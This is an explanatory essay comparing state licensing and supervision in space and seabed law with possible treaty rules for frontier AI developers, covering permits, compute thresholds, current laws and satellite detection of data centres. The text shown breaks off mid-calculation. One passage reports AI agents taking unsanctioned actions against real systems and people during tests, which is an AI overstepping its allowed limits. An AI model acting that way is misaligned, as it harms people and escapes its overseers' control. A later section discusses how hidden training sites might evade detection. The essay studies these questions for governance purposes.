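# Would state authorization and supervision, as in space and seabed law, work for frontier AI developers?

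## What do space and seabed law ask of states whose companies operate there?

Treaties bind the states that join them, and private companies are hardly ever parties. In outer space and on the deep seabed, where no state is sovereign, governments have dealt with this by requiring each company to get a state's permission or sponsorship before it operates. That state must then supervise the company and answer to other states. The space rules date from the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. The seabed rules come from the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea of 1982, which states amended on this point in 1994. A treaty on artificial intelligence might use the same arrangement for the few companies that train the most capable AI models. Whether it could depends on the details, which differ considerably between space and the seabed.

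Both forms are exceptions to the ordinary rule that a state is not normally responsible for what private people and companies do, even when they are its own nationals. The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that codifies international law, set out this rule in its 2001 articles on state responsibility (the consequences a state faces when it breaks an international obligation). An act counts as the state's own if a state organ, such as a ministry or the police, did it, or if someone did it on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. International law could in theory attribute to a state everything its citizens and corporations do, but it does not, partly to keep states from answering for conduct they were not involved in, and partly because private persons act on their own behalf.

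A state can still be at fault over a private act. In 1923 assassins in Greece killed the head and several members of an international commission marking out the Greek-Albanian border. Jurists advising the League of Nations concluded that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it neglected reasonable measures to prevent it and to catch and try the culprits. Similarly, when a mob storms an embassy, the host state is responsible only for its own failure to protect the building or try to get it back. States can agree to stricter rules by treaty, and most lawyers think they did so for space.

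### Space: responsibility, liability and registration

Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, states "shall bear international responsibility for national activities in outer space", whether government agencies or "non-governmental entities", such as companies, carry them on (UN Office for Outer Space Affairs, *United Nations Treaties and Principles on Outer Space*). States must also ensure that these activities conform to the treaty, and private activities require "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". Authorization is the state's prior permission, usually a licence. Continuing supervision is monitoring for as long as the activity lasts, with power to correct or stop it. The treaty doesn't define "national activities" or the "appropriate" state. Pedrazzi (2008), in *Outer Space, Liability for Damage*, thinks both the company's home state and the state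 it operates from can qualify, so one company may have two responsible states.

Article VII makes a launching state liable for damage that the launched object does to another state party or its people, on the ground, in the air or in space. A launching state is one that launches the object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. Pedrazzi points out that the article does not expressly require fault, or even a broken rule. The Liability Convention of 1972 later settled where fault matters. Article VII also has no express link to Article VI, so one state can be required to supervise a company while another must pay for its accident.

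Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the state that has an object on its registry keeps jurisdiction and control over it in space, so that state's law still applies to a satellite in orbit. Pedrazzi sees registration as a way to channel responsibility and liability towards a single state, though other states keep their own.

Suppose a British company pays an American firm to launch its satellite from Florida. Britain has to authorize and supervise the satellite's operation. The United States is a launching state because the rocket left from its territory. Britain is very likely one too, since on the prevailing view the company's purchase of the launch counts as a purchase by Britain. If a fragment of the satellite damages a house in Brazil, Brazil can claim compensation from either government.

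National law sets most of the practical requirements for authorization and supervision. One example is the model satellite licence in *CAP 2210* (2025), from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), which also regulates spaceflight. To get the licence, a company must show that it has reduced the risks of its mission to the point where any further precaution would be grossly out of proportion to the safety gained. It cannot reject a precaution on the grounds that it can't afford it. At least ten working days before launch, it must provide its insurance policy and report its intended orbit, unless the regulator agrees to other timing. It later needs the regulator's approval to move the satellite to another orbital location or let someone else operate it. It must also keep an up-to-date plan for disposing of the satellite. One condition forbids the company to do anything that could make the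 United Kingdom liable under international law or put the country in breach of its obligations, which turns the state's treaty duties into duties of the company.

As part of this supervision, the operator fills in a yearly red-amber-green "health check" on the spacecraft's subsystems, which the CAA expressly ties to Article VI. Inspectors can also visit, examine equipment, take away samples and documents, and demand entry at any hour if delay might endanger the public. A company that ignores its duties can lose the right to operate. Foreign victims' claims go to the British government, and the company must insure and indemnify the government up to a limit. That limit may not apply if the company was grossly negligent or breached its licence. If the satellite stays in orbit, the indemnity continues after the licence ends.

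Other states can do much less than this and still have a system of supervision. They often attach technical, financial or administrative conditions to an authorization (Cesari, Hobe and Mosteshar, *Responsibility in Space Law*), but the treaty has no minimum list. The closest thing to one is the UN General Assembly's *Recommendations on national legislation relevant to the peaceful exploration* (2013), which suggests that continuing supervision can mean on-site inspections or just "a more general reporting requirement", with suspension, revocation or penalties as possible sanctions. The Assembly added that none of this was an authoritative interpretation of the treaties. States that inspect sites and states that only require reports may therefore both believe that they comply with Article VI.

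### Two readings of Article VI

On the prevailing reading, when a company licensed by a state breaks the treaty, the company's act counts as the state's own. Pedrazzi calls this an important departure from the ordinary rules of attribution. The argument for this reading starts from the article's wording, which makes states responsible for national activities, including those of non-governmental entities, *and* for assuring that those activities conform to the treaty. If the article covered only what the state itself did, directly or through a company it controlled, the first responsibility would add nothing to ordinary international law.

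The negotiating history supports this side. The Soviet Union wanted to keep private business out of space, and the United States wanted to let it in. They compromised by allowing companies to operate there if a state took responsibility for them. Jack Wright Nelson, a space lawyer, recounts this history in Völkerrechtsblog's *129 Words and the Weight of Worlds* (2025). He notes that the agreed text came almost verbatim from the Soviet draft, and that the Americans asked only to replace "nongovernmental bodies corporate" with "nongovernmental entities". In the Soviet view, a country could allow private space companies, but other countries would deal with its government.

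On the minority reading, the state owes only authorization and supervision. Pedrazzi reports that a state could then escape responsibility by proving that it had carried out those duties and that the company had acted beyond the state's control. Curtis Schmeichel's 2010 book, as summarised by Völkerrechtsblog, takes "national activities" to mean activities of the nation, just as "national appropriation" elsewhere in the treaty is usually thought to mean appropriation by a state. Steven Bartz adds that the word "national" is missing from the sentence on authorization and supervision. This reading creates a problem, because the duty to assure conformity also applies only to "national activities". Purely private missions might then not have to conform to the treaty at all, at a time when commercial providers account for about 70% of launches.

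Nelson thinks the two readings mostly lead to the same result. A state cannot lawfully license what the treaty forbids the state itself to do. If an arms manufacturer tested weapons on the Moon, its government would either have authorized the test or failed to notice it, and would have broken the treaty on both readings. That seems right for flagrant cases. But the readings lead to different results when a state licenses a company carefully and inspects it properly, and the company still breaks the rules by hiding what it does. The state has then broken the treaty on the prevailing reading but not on the minority one.

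State practice is only limited help in deciding which activities are "national". Many spacefaring states have passed laws to license companies on their territory and their nationals abroad, and Pedrazzi takes this as support for a broad reading of the term. He also allows that these states may only be protecting themselves against the broadest interpretation. A prudent government would pass much the same law whichever reading it accepted.

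Neither reading gives a regulator any domestic power. In the United States, some treaty provisions become domestic law on ratification, while others are promises that Congress has to carry out by statute. Montgomery (2018), in *US Regulators May Not Prevent Private Space Activity*, argues that Article VI needs such a statute because "shall require" refers to some further act and does not specify which activities need oversight or which agency should provide it. She relies on *Medellín v. Texas*, a 2008 case in which the Supreme Court held that the President could not make state courts obey a judgment of the International Court of Justice when Congress had passed no law requiring them to. If the President cannot carry out such a treaty on his own, an agency cannot either.

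Montgomery is referring to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses rocket launches but not what the payload does afterwards. In 1999 the FAA withheld a favourable review from a company planning a nuclear-powered space tug, because no part of the government would have had oversight of the tug in orbit. In 2016 it cleared a lunar lander from Moon Express, reasoning that it could hold the company to the promises in its application, but warned that later missions might need new legislation. A statute lets the FAA stop a launch that would jeopardise a foreign policy interest, but Montgomery argues that the agency cannot use that power to enforce a treaty provision that Congress has not enacted.

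Montgomery's paper expressly leaves aside what the United States owes other countries. Under settled law, a state may not use its domestic law to excuse its failure to perform a treaty. So if she is right, the United States could be answerable to other countries for a company that no American official had the power to stop.

### Seabed: a sponsor and a contract

The International Seabed Authority deals directly with companies that mine the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea calls this the Area, and its minerals belong to humankind as a whole. The Authority, whose members are 167 states and the European Union, regulates all mining there. *Deep Seabed Mining* (Reece Thomas, 2024) explains that a company needs both a licence from the Authority and the sponsorship of a member state.

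Under Article 153 of the convention, a private company can apply to mine the Area only if it has a sponsoring state, a member state that vouches for it. The company must also have that state's nationality or be effectively controlled by that state or its nationals. The Pacific island state of Nauru, for example, became the sponsoring state of Nauru Ocean Resources (NORI), a Nauruan company. NORI is now a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that wants to collect polymetallic nodules, lumps on the seabed that contain nickel, cobalt and copper.

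NORI then had to submit a plan of work to the Authority. The Legal and Technical Commission, a panel of experts, reviews each plan and advises the Council, the Authority's 36-member executive, which approves or rejects it. An approved plan takes the form of a contract between the Authority and the company. NORI signed one for exploration in 2011, and Nauru is not a party to it. The Authority can enforce the contract directly against NORI and has a right under the convention to inspect installations in the Area.

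Nauru's own obligation is separate. Under Article 139, a state has the "responsibility to ensure" that its companies, and those that it or its nationals effectively control, follow the convention's rules on the Area. *Are UNCLOS States Parties Ready to Meet their Obligation to Ensure*, from UiT The Arctic University of Norway, explains that "responsibility" here means an obligation and does not make the company's acts the state's own. Article 153(4) also requires states to help the Authority by taking all measures necessary to secure compliance. Annex III, Article 4 sets the test for a sponsoring state, which must have laws, regulations and administrative measures that are "reasonably appropriate for securing compliance by persons under its jurisdiction".

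This is a duty of due diligence, as a 2011 advisory opinion on the seabed rules confirmed. A state breaches it by making inadequate efforts, not merely because harm occurred. If NORI broke its contract and damaged the seabed, NORI would be liable, but Nauru would owe nothing so long as it had passed and enforced suitable laws. This is close to the minority reading of Article VI, except that the seabed treaty includes the rule in its text.

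So far the procedure has led only to exploration contracts, of which Reece Thomas counted 31 in 2024. The Authority had still not finished its rules for commercial extraction in mid-2026. By then The Metals Company was also seeking permits from the United States, which has never ratified the convention.

### The two models side by side

| | Space model | Seabed model |
|---|---|---|
| Who permits the company to act? | A state, by licence | The Seabed Authority, by contract, once a state has sponsored the company |
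| Who supervises it? | The state | The sponsoring state and the Authority |
| Who pays for damage? | The launching state or states, which may recover the money from the company | The company, for its own wrongful acts; the sponsoring state only if damage results from its failure to exercise due diligence |
| Which international body takes part? | None that authorizes or inspects companies | The Seabed Authority, which makes the rules, signs the contract and can inspect |

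International bodies have some role in space. States send details of the objects they register to the UN Secretary-General, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) allocates radio frequencies and coordinates satellites in certain orbits. But Sandler (2025) writes in *Governing Outer Space* that the ITU coordinates and "does not authorize", and believes that no spacefaring nation would accept supranational supervision of its activities in space.

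Space and seabed law offer two different models, and someone drafting an AI treaty would have to choose between them or decide which parts to take from each. In space law, no international body supervises the state, but the state may have to pay for an accident it did everything to prevent, which gives it a reason of its own to be careful about licences. In seabed law, a conscientious state risks little, and the convention relies instead on the International Seabed Authority, which can refuse the company a contract. A treaty that copied the seabed's mild duty without a body like the Authority would constrain states very little, because each state would judge for itself whether its own laws were good enough and would owe nothing if it was right. A treaty could also combine space law's state liability with an international body like the Authority, though neither regime has tried that.

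### The AI terms

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. A model begins as a very large set of numbers with no useful arrangement. During a training run, which lasts weeks or months, thousands of specialised chips in data centres process enormous quantities of text and other data and gradually adjust the numbers to improve the model's outputs. The processing this takes is called compute and is measured in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Running the finished model also takes compute. The final numbers, called the model weights, are stored in a computer file, and anyone who copies it has the model without paying for the training run. Most frontier developers closely guard the weights of their best models. Some companies publish theirs, and anyone can download such an open-weight model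 and run it on their own machines.

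## What would such a rule ask of AI developers, and how close are today's laws?

An AI treaty could take over the central sentence of Article VI almost word for word: a frontier developer needs the authorization and continuing supervision of a state. That leaves open which of the developer's activities need permission. In a space mission the launch is the obvious moment, because most of the risk to other people begins there. A developer takes several steps that could do harm, some of them months before a customer sees the model, so an AI clause would have to name them. It could read:

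> 1. Without the responsible state's authorization, a frontier developer may not (a) start a training run above the agreed threshold, (b) deploy the resulting model inside the company, (c) offer it to customers or (d) publish its weights.
> 2. The responsible state may authorize a step only if the developer has shown that it can keep the risks of that step within limits set by the parties.
> 3. The responsible state shall supervise the developer for as long as it trains, keeps or runs the model.
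> 4. The responsible state shall have the legal power and technical means to halt a training run, cut off access to a model and prevent publication of its weights.

The responsible state is the one a treaty would charge with authorizing and supervising a given AI developer. No treaty contains such a clause, though researchers, campaigners and some developers have proposed most of its parts.

### When should a developer need permission?

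The simplest rule would require developers to get a single permit to release a model. This is closest to a launch licence, since officials can test a finished model just before the public starts using it. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a plan for an American federal law, also puts its main check at this stage. It would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, to evaluate the most capable models before their public release.

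But an unreleased model can do damage, whereas a satellite still in its factory endangers hardly anyone. A thief who copied the model's weights could retrain it to remove its safeguards. Testing can be dangerous too. In July 2026, two developers and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, disclosed that AI agents had taken unsanctioned actions against real systems and people during tests. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) report in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that the institute recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. A permit required only for release would come too late to prevent such events in tests of unreleased models.

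Developers also use new models internally, including for research towards the next model. A company that used its best model only internally would never need a release permit, whatever it did with the model. OpenAI sees early signs that AI is speeding up AI development, and it concedes that evaluations tied to release may not give governments enough visibility. It therefore wants certified outside assessors to periodically review internal use and the security of model weights.

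If developers needed a permit before training, the regulator would decide before there were any weights to steal and when a refusal would cost the company least. But nobody would yet know what the model could do, so the regulator could judge only the plan and the company. Seabed law deals with a similar problem in stages, requiring one contract to explore and another to mine. An AI regulator could likewise permit training based on the plan, then decide about release once it has test results.

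Internal use is harder to define, because developers constantly run partly trained versions of a model to measure its progress. A separate permit for each version would be unworkable. Instead, the training permit could cover tests in a sealed environment, under strict conditions for keeping it sealed. The developer would need further approval before giving the model access to the internet or to the developer's research systems.

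Publishing a model's weights should count as a separate step. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it from customers, but once the weights are published, it can't recall the copies other people have downloaded. In this respect, publishing weights is more like a space launch than an ordinary release is. It is arguably worse, since an operator can still steer a satellite after launch.

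Other writers divide the process differently. A Lawfare essay on licensing distinguishes three stages: acquiring the hardware, training the model and deploying it. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests risk assessments and pre-approvals, usage reports from data centres, and a regulatory gate before release. Either scheme could fit the clause if "deployment" included deployment inside the company. The four steps also need not require four applications, because a regulator could issue one licence per model, with points at which the developer must stop and wait.

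Each extra step adds cost and delay, which large companies can bear more easily than small ones. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's plan of the same title, calls audit and evaluation requirements a tollbooth for a startup trying to reach the frontier. The burden on startups depends largely on where the threshold lies and who pays for the checks. A high threshold would exempt most startups until they could afford a very expensive training run, and by then they could probably afford the application too.

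### What should trigger the duty?

A rule requiring permission before training needs a threshold that developers can measure in advance. Compute works because a company has to plan how many operations a training run will take. California's frontier law applies above 10²⁶ FLOP, and the EU presumes serious risk above 10²⁵. Treaty proposals tend to set lower limits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵, a ten-thousandfold difference. Treaty parties would have to keep revising the figure, since better algorithms get the same capability from less compute.

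Capability tests are more directly related to danger than compute is, but they can't be run until there is a model to test. The American executive order of June 2026 uses such tests. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, three agencies must maintain a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A treaty could hardly rely on a secret test, because other states couldn't tell whether a model had reached that level. But it could use compute to decide who needs permission to train, and published capability tests to decide who needs permission for the later steps.

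### What would the developer have to show?

An applicant for a British satellite licence must show that it has reduced its risks enough, and engineers can at least estimate how likely a collision is. American nuclear regulation goes further, with a numerical goal of keeping the chance of damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000 per year. Scholefield and colleagues cite that figure as a model for AI, where a developer might have to present a "safety case", a structured argument that it has identified the hazards and kept each risk below a set limit.

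The evidence for such an argument is still weak. Developers and government institutes test models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. But small changes in a test's wording can change the result considerably, and nobody can list every way a model might cause harm. The UK institute said in 2024 that its evaluations could not certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues recount Luca Righetti's argument that a model that can't answer hard biology questions is probably no use to a would-be bioterrorist, but one that can answer them may still be unable to help a novice build a weapon.

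Righetti assumes that officials will have to prove a model dangerous, and recommends experiments that would convince the public, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with AI help. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would put the burden on the developer, as in other high-risk industries. Ideally, they would require the developer to explain how its system reaches conclusions, but they admit that this isn't possible in practice and propose broader risk assessments instead.

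Authorization settles this dispute in the regulator's favour, since an applicant who can't make its case gets no licence. The standard of proof is therefore very important, because a regulator that required proof of safety couldn't approve any frontier model today, while accepting any plausible plan would mean approving them all. In the near term, a licence would probably depend a good deal on things inspectors already know how to check, such as how well the company protects its model weights and who has authority to stop a release. Scholefield and colleagues recommend audits of this kind because they are routine in other dangerous industries. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, visits nuclear facilities and interviews staff about their attitudes to safety.

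### What would supervision add, and what must the state be able to stop?

Unlike a satellite, which changes little after launch apart from wear and the occasional manoeuvre, a model changes throughout training and again whenever the developer retrains it or connects it to new tools. Continuing supervision would therefore have to include tests at intervals during training and a fresh approval for any upgrade that makes the model much more capable, similar to the approval a British satellite operator needs to move a satellite to another orbital location. It would also include prompt reports of accidents. Khan points out that nobody can tell whether a report is complete if the developer both writes it and decides what to redact, and she suggests that the developer file a confidential, unredacted copy with a regulator.

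The power to stop takes a different form at each step. During training, the state could order the developer to halt or the data centre to cut off its computing power. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the state could order the developer to close access. With open weights, the state has this power only before publication, and afterwards officials can do little more than pursue the websites that host copies. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to build in a full shutdown capability before they began to train a covered model, but the governor vetoed it.

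OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about whether governments should be able to block a model's release. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would recommend precautions but could not block a release, and if the agency missed a statutory deadline, the company could go ahead without penalty. Anthropic's framework (2026), published eight days later, would require developers to test the most capable models for catastrophic risks, bring in external evaluators and disclose the results. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that governments could stop models with a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", and that fines would depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance.

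Khan observes that OpenAI's check would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models. If an overworked agency doesn't finish in time, OpenAI's deadline lets the developer proceed, whereas a true licence would make it wait. This is the main reason OpenAI's mandatory evaluation falls short of authorization, even though it would come at the same stage as a release permit. Anthropic's version comes closer, but its proposed veto covers deployment, so a government could still lack the power to refuse a training run.

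### The closest proposals

Scholefield and colleagues end their review by proposing a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. It would make development above a compute threshold depend on the results of audits, rather than ban it outright. Public AI safety institutes would set and revise the threshold. They would test models during development, at intervals they approve, with access to some or all of the models' inner workings. Accredited private firms could audit security and management. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much compute each uses.

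If an institute found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the state would have to ensure that the developer paused. States would bear "ultimate responsibility" for enforcement, the same division of labour as in space law. The treaty would ideally also cover military and government models. Scholefield and colleagues think it could work only if the United States and China joined.

The proposal doesn't clearly require permission before a training run starts. It says that institutes "should be convinced" that a model poses no unacceptable risk, which sounds like a licence requirement, but it also tells states to pause development when the institutes determine that the risk *is* unacceptable, which sounds like a power to object. If a developer's tests were inconclusive, it would have to wait under the first reading but could continue under the second. A drafter who wanted to require authorization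 would have to say that training may not begin, or continue past a given point, without written approval.

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, is more explicit about permission. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes national regulators with three kinds of licence:

- A training licence, for any developer that plans to use more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The applicant must present detailed plans for reducing risk, including procedures for shutting down a system that becomes too dangerous.
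- A compute licence, for data centres and cloud companies with a capacity above 10¹⁷ operations per second. They must track their hardware and verify who their customers are.
- An application licence, for companies that build products on a licensed model. Approval is automatic unless the product makes the model significantly more capable.

The compute licence would also cover facilities much smaller than the largest data centres. A facility running at the limit of 10¹⁷ operations per second would need a little over three years to perform the 10²⁵ operations that require a training licence. ControlAI presumably wants the limit this low so that a developer can't avoid notice by splitting a run between smaller facilities. Scholefield and colleagues describe a related plan in which compute providers refuse service to any firm without a training licence. This would give the regulator a second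 way to stop a run if the developer ignored the regulator.

The application licence has no close equivalent in the space model and would cover far more companies than the other two licences. ControlAI's American version would require applicants to declare their product's purpose and sector. Even with automatic approval, that is a lot of paperwork for businesses that have little influence over whether the underlying model is dangerous. A treaty aimed at frontier developers could omit this licence and require new approval only for companies that substantially increase a model's capabilities.

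ControlAI would also prohibit some things outright, including AI that surpasses humans at general tasks and AI that improves other AI. These bans would apply even below the compute thresholds, and a regulator could revoke a violator's licence, delete its systems and seek criminal penalties. The bans go beyond authorization, and the one on AI improving AI would outlaw work that OpenAI describes as already under way. Some of the treaties in Scholefield and colleagues' review are similarly strict. Tolga Bilge's, for example, would prohibit any training run above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A state could accept the clause above without accepting any of this, since a licensing rule leaves the parties to decide how much risk is too much.

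In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) also consider more than release. They argue that rules can constrain both the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit.

### What do current laws require?

None of the main current rules requires developers to get permission before starting a training run. President Biden's 2023 executive order did require companies to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in 2025. The current rules differ considerably in what they require after a run starts.

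| Rule | What it amounts to | Can the state block a model? |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September 2026 | A promise | No |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Voluntary early access for the government | No |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Publication and reporting | No, but it can punish violations |
| EU AI Act | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction and reporting | Yes, it can have a model withdrawn from the EU market |
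| China's generative AI rules | Assessment and filing before a public launch | Yes, for services to the public |
| US export order to Anthropic, June 2026 | Permission for foreign access to particular models | Yes, for those models |

The White House accord is the weakest of these. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX committed to internal controls that monitor what their models can do and keep them from breaking into computer systems, to outside audits, and to an independent board committee that reviews compliance. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no means of enforcement.

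In December the companies agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that each is to form a safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the accord as a path towards self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves questions open. A licence application might well include an auditor's report and proof of internal controls, but under the accord there is no licence to revoke if a company misses a deadline or fails its audit.

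The June executive order also relies on consent. Its framework lets developers voluntarily give the government access to covered models for 30 days before deployment, as Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* adds that the order expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements. The government then kept the framework confidential. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than two dozen other groups asked Trump to publish it, arguing that a framework known only to the largest companies could favour them over smaller and open-source developers. If America carried out a treaty this way, other states would also object to the secrecy, because they couldn't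 see what standard its officials applied.

California's SB 53 is binding, but it is mainly a reporting law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes its approach as one in which the state trusts developers to design their own safety practices, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies ways to verify what they say. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. SB 53 does cover internal use, one of the steps a release permit would miss, by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from that use. They must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but a developer that follows its published plan and reports honestly is unlikely to be penalized, even if the plan is poor. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*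 makes the broader criticism that no current law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks.

The EU AI Act comes closer to the clause. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has met, or will meet, the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. It must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. It doesn't have to wait for approval, but the Commission can require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it for refusing. These duties apply to developers that put a model on the EU market, so one that keeps a model for its own research can largely avoid them.

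Even this is unusual. Schwab and colleagues compared the EU with nineteen other jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China, and found that only the EU legally requires model developers to carry out evaluations. Across the sample, only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law, and almost no evaluation body had the power to act on its findings. They also report Anton Leicht's view that the EU's enforcement of its repeatedly delayed AI Act against frontier developers is politically fragile.

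China's rules look most like a licence. Under its 2023 interim measures, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice officials review the service before launch rather than simply registering it, and they can also order the company to suspend it. But the assessment mostly covers prohibited content and data handling, and the measures exempt research and internal use that involve no service to the public in mainland China. As with a launch-style permit, a company could therefore train a dangerous model and use it internally for months without having to file.

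The United States has blocked frontier models without a licensing law. On 12 June 2026, ten days after the order that disclaimed licensing, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement covered access by any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* recounts that the company announced the same day that it was disabling access to both models. The administration also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. ARI calls the result a de facto licensing scheme.

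The episode showed that a government can very quickly cut users off from a model that runs on a company's own servers. It was a crude form of authorization because the government had not published its order, so other developers could not learn what they would have to show to avoid the same treatment. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the use of export law as unprecedented and legally uncertain. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* points out that export controls are designed for items that move from one country to another, whereas most users reach these models over the internet while the weights stay on American servers.

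Export law also gives officials no obvious authority over a training run inside the United States, or over a model that only Americans use. To carry out the AI clause in full, Congress would probably have to pass a statute specifying which steps need permission and authorizing an agency to refuse it. If Montgomery is right about Article VI, ratifying the treaty would not by itself give any agency that power.

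## Can a state see a training run as it sees a launch or a mining ship?

A rule that requires permission before training is of little use unless the state would notice a developer that trained without asking. Space regulators seldom worry about this, since a rocket launch is very conspicuous. A training run happens inside a building, and people outside may never learn of it. This difference does not by itself show that the space and seabed models fail for AI, because regulators in those fields can see a launch or a mining ship but see much less of the rest of the mission or the mining.

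### What outsiders see of launches and mines

Several countries have missile-warning satellites that detect the heat of a large rocket soon after ignition. Launch operators also publish warnings in advance so that aircraft and ships can stay clear. Radar can usually track satellites in low orbit that are more than about ten centimetres across, and the US military publishes a catalogue of most of the objects it tracks.

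This doesn't stop every unauthorized launch. In December 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American satellites' use of radio, refused permission for four satellites from the startup Swarm Technologies because it feared they were too small to track reliably. An Indian rocket carried them into orbit the next month anyway. Swarm later agreed to pay $900,000. The launch was public, so the company was unlikely to escape notice, but the regulator could only punish it afterwards.

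The state also sees much less of a satellite's condition than of its position. The operator knows best whether a battery is failing or whether enough fuel remains to dispose of the spacecraft, so British operators fill in a yearly health check for their satellites themselves.

Seabed regulators depend even more on the company. A nodule-mining ship is large and stays over the same stretch of ocean for weeks. It broadcasts its position to avoid collisions, and radar satellites can often find a ship that stops broadcasting. But the vehicle that collects the nodules works about four kilometres down, where no satellite can see it. The company, or scientists it pays, usually place the instruments in the water that measure how much seabed the vehicle has stripped and how far the sediment cloud has drifted. The International Seabed Authority can inspect, but it relies heavily on its contractors'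 annual reports. During a trial by NORI in 2022, water carrying sediment and nodule fragments overflowed from the ship into the sea. The public learned of it the following year from leaked footage.

Seabed mining is a closer comparison for AI than a space launch is. A state can find a mining ship without help, but it needs the company's records or its own inspectors to know what is happening on the seabed. Similarly, a state may be able to find a data center without knowing what work its chips are doing or what the resulting model can do.

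### The building

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can reliably detect a facility only if it draws about 10 megawatts or more. That is enough power to run roughly 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia AI chips that researchers often use as a unit of computing capacity.

Such a site is recognisable in satellite images mainly by its cooling equipment. Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so a 10-megawatt data centre needs rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The building may cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so that much cooling beside a small building is unusual. But a site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and a hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with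 no distinctive equipment outside.

The 10-megawatt figure comes from one open study by Joshua Clymer, whose classifier found every data centre above that size in his sample and missed all four below it. Four is a very small number, and intelligence agencies may well do better. But the figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think one with 100,000 would be hard to conceal.

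Electricity use can narrow the search for a training run but is seldom enough to identify one. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which probably misses some. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw large, steady loads. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some with capacities of up to 500 megawatts.

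Records of who bought the chips account for more of them than searches for data centres do. The research group Epoch AI has catalogued the largest AI data centres using permits, company documents and satellite images. The catalogue includes only large sites that Epoch could confirm from public sources, and it covers 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch also traced 15.7 million chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them, though not always to a particular building. It attributed another 1.12 million to China, and the other 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which is enough for a hundred sites of 10,000 chips each.

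A licensing state can do things on its own territory that a foreign observer cannot, such as demand records from electricity companies, check building permits and make cloud companies identify their customers. It could also register chips as companies buy them. New chips are much easier to track than those already sold, because one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced chips and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. The state could also easily find an established developer's main data centres, since customers, investors and staff know about them. It would be harder to find an unannounced site or a company that never applied for a licence.

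### What could a developer train at the limit of detection?

How much a hidden 10,000-chip site matters depends on what its owner could train there. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so suppose the developer gets 40% of that speed:

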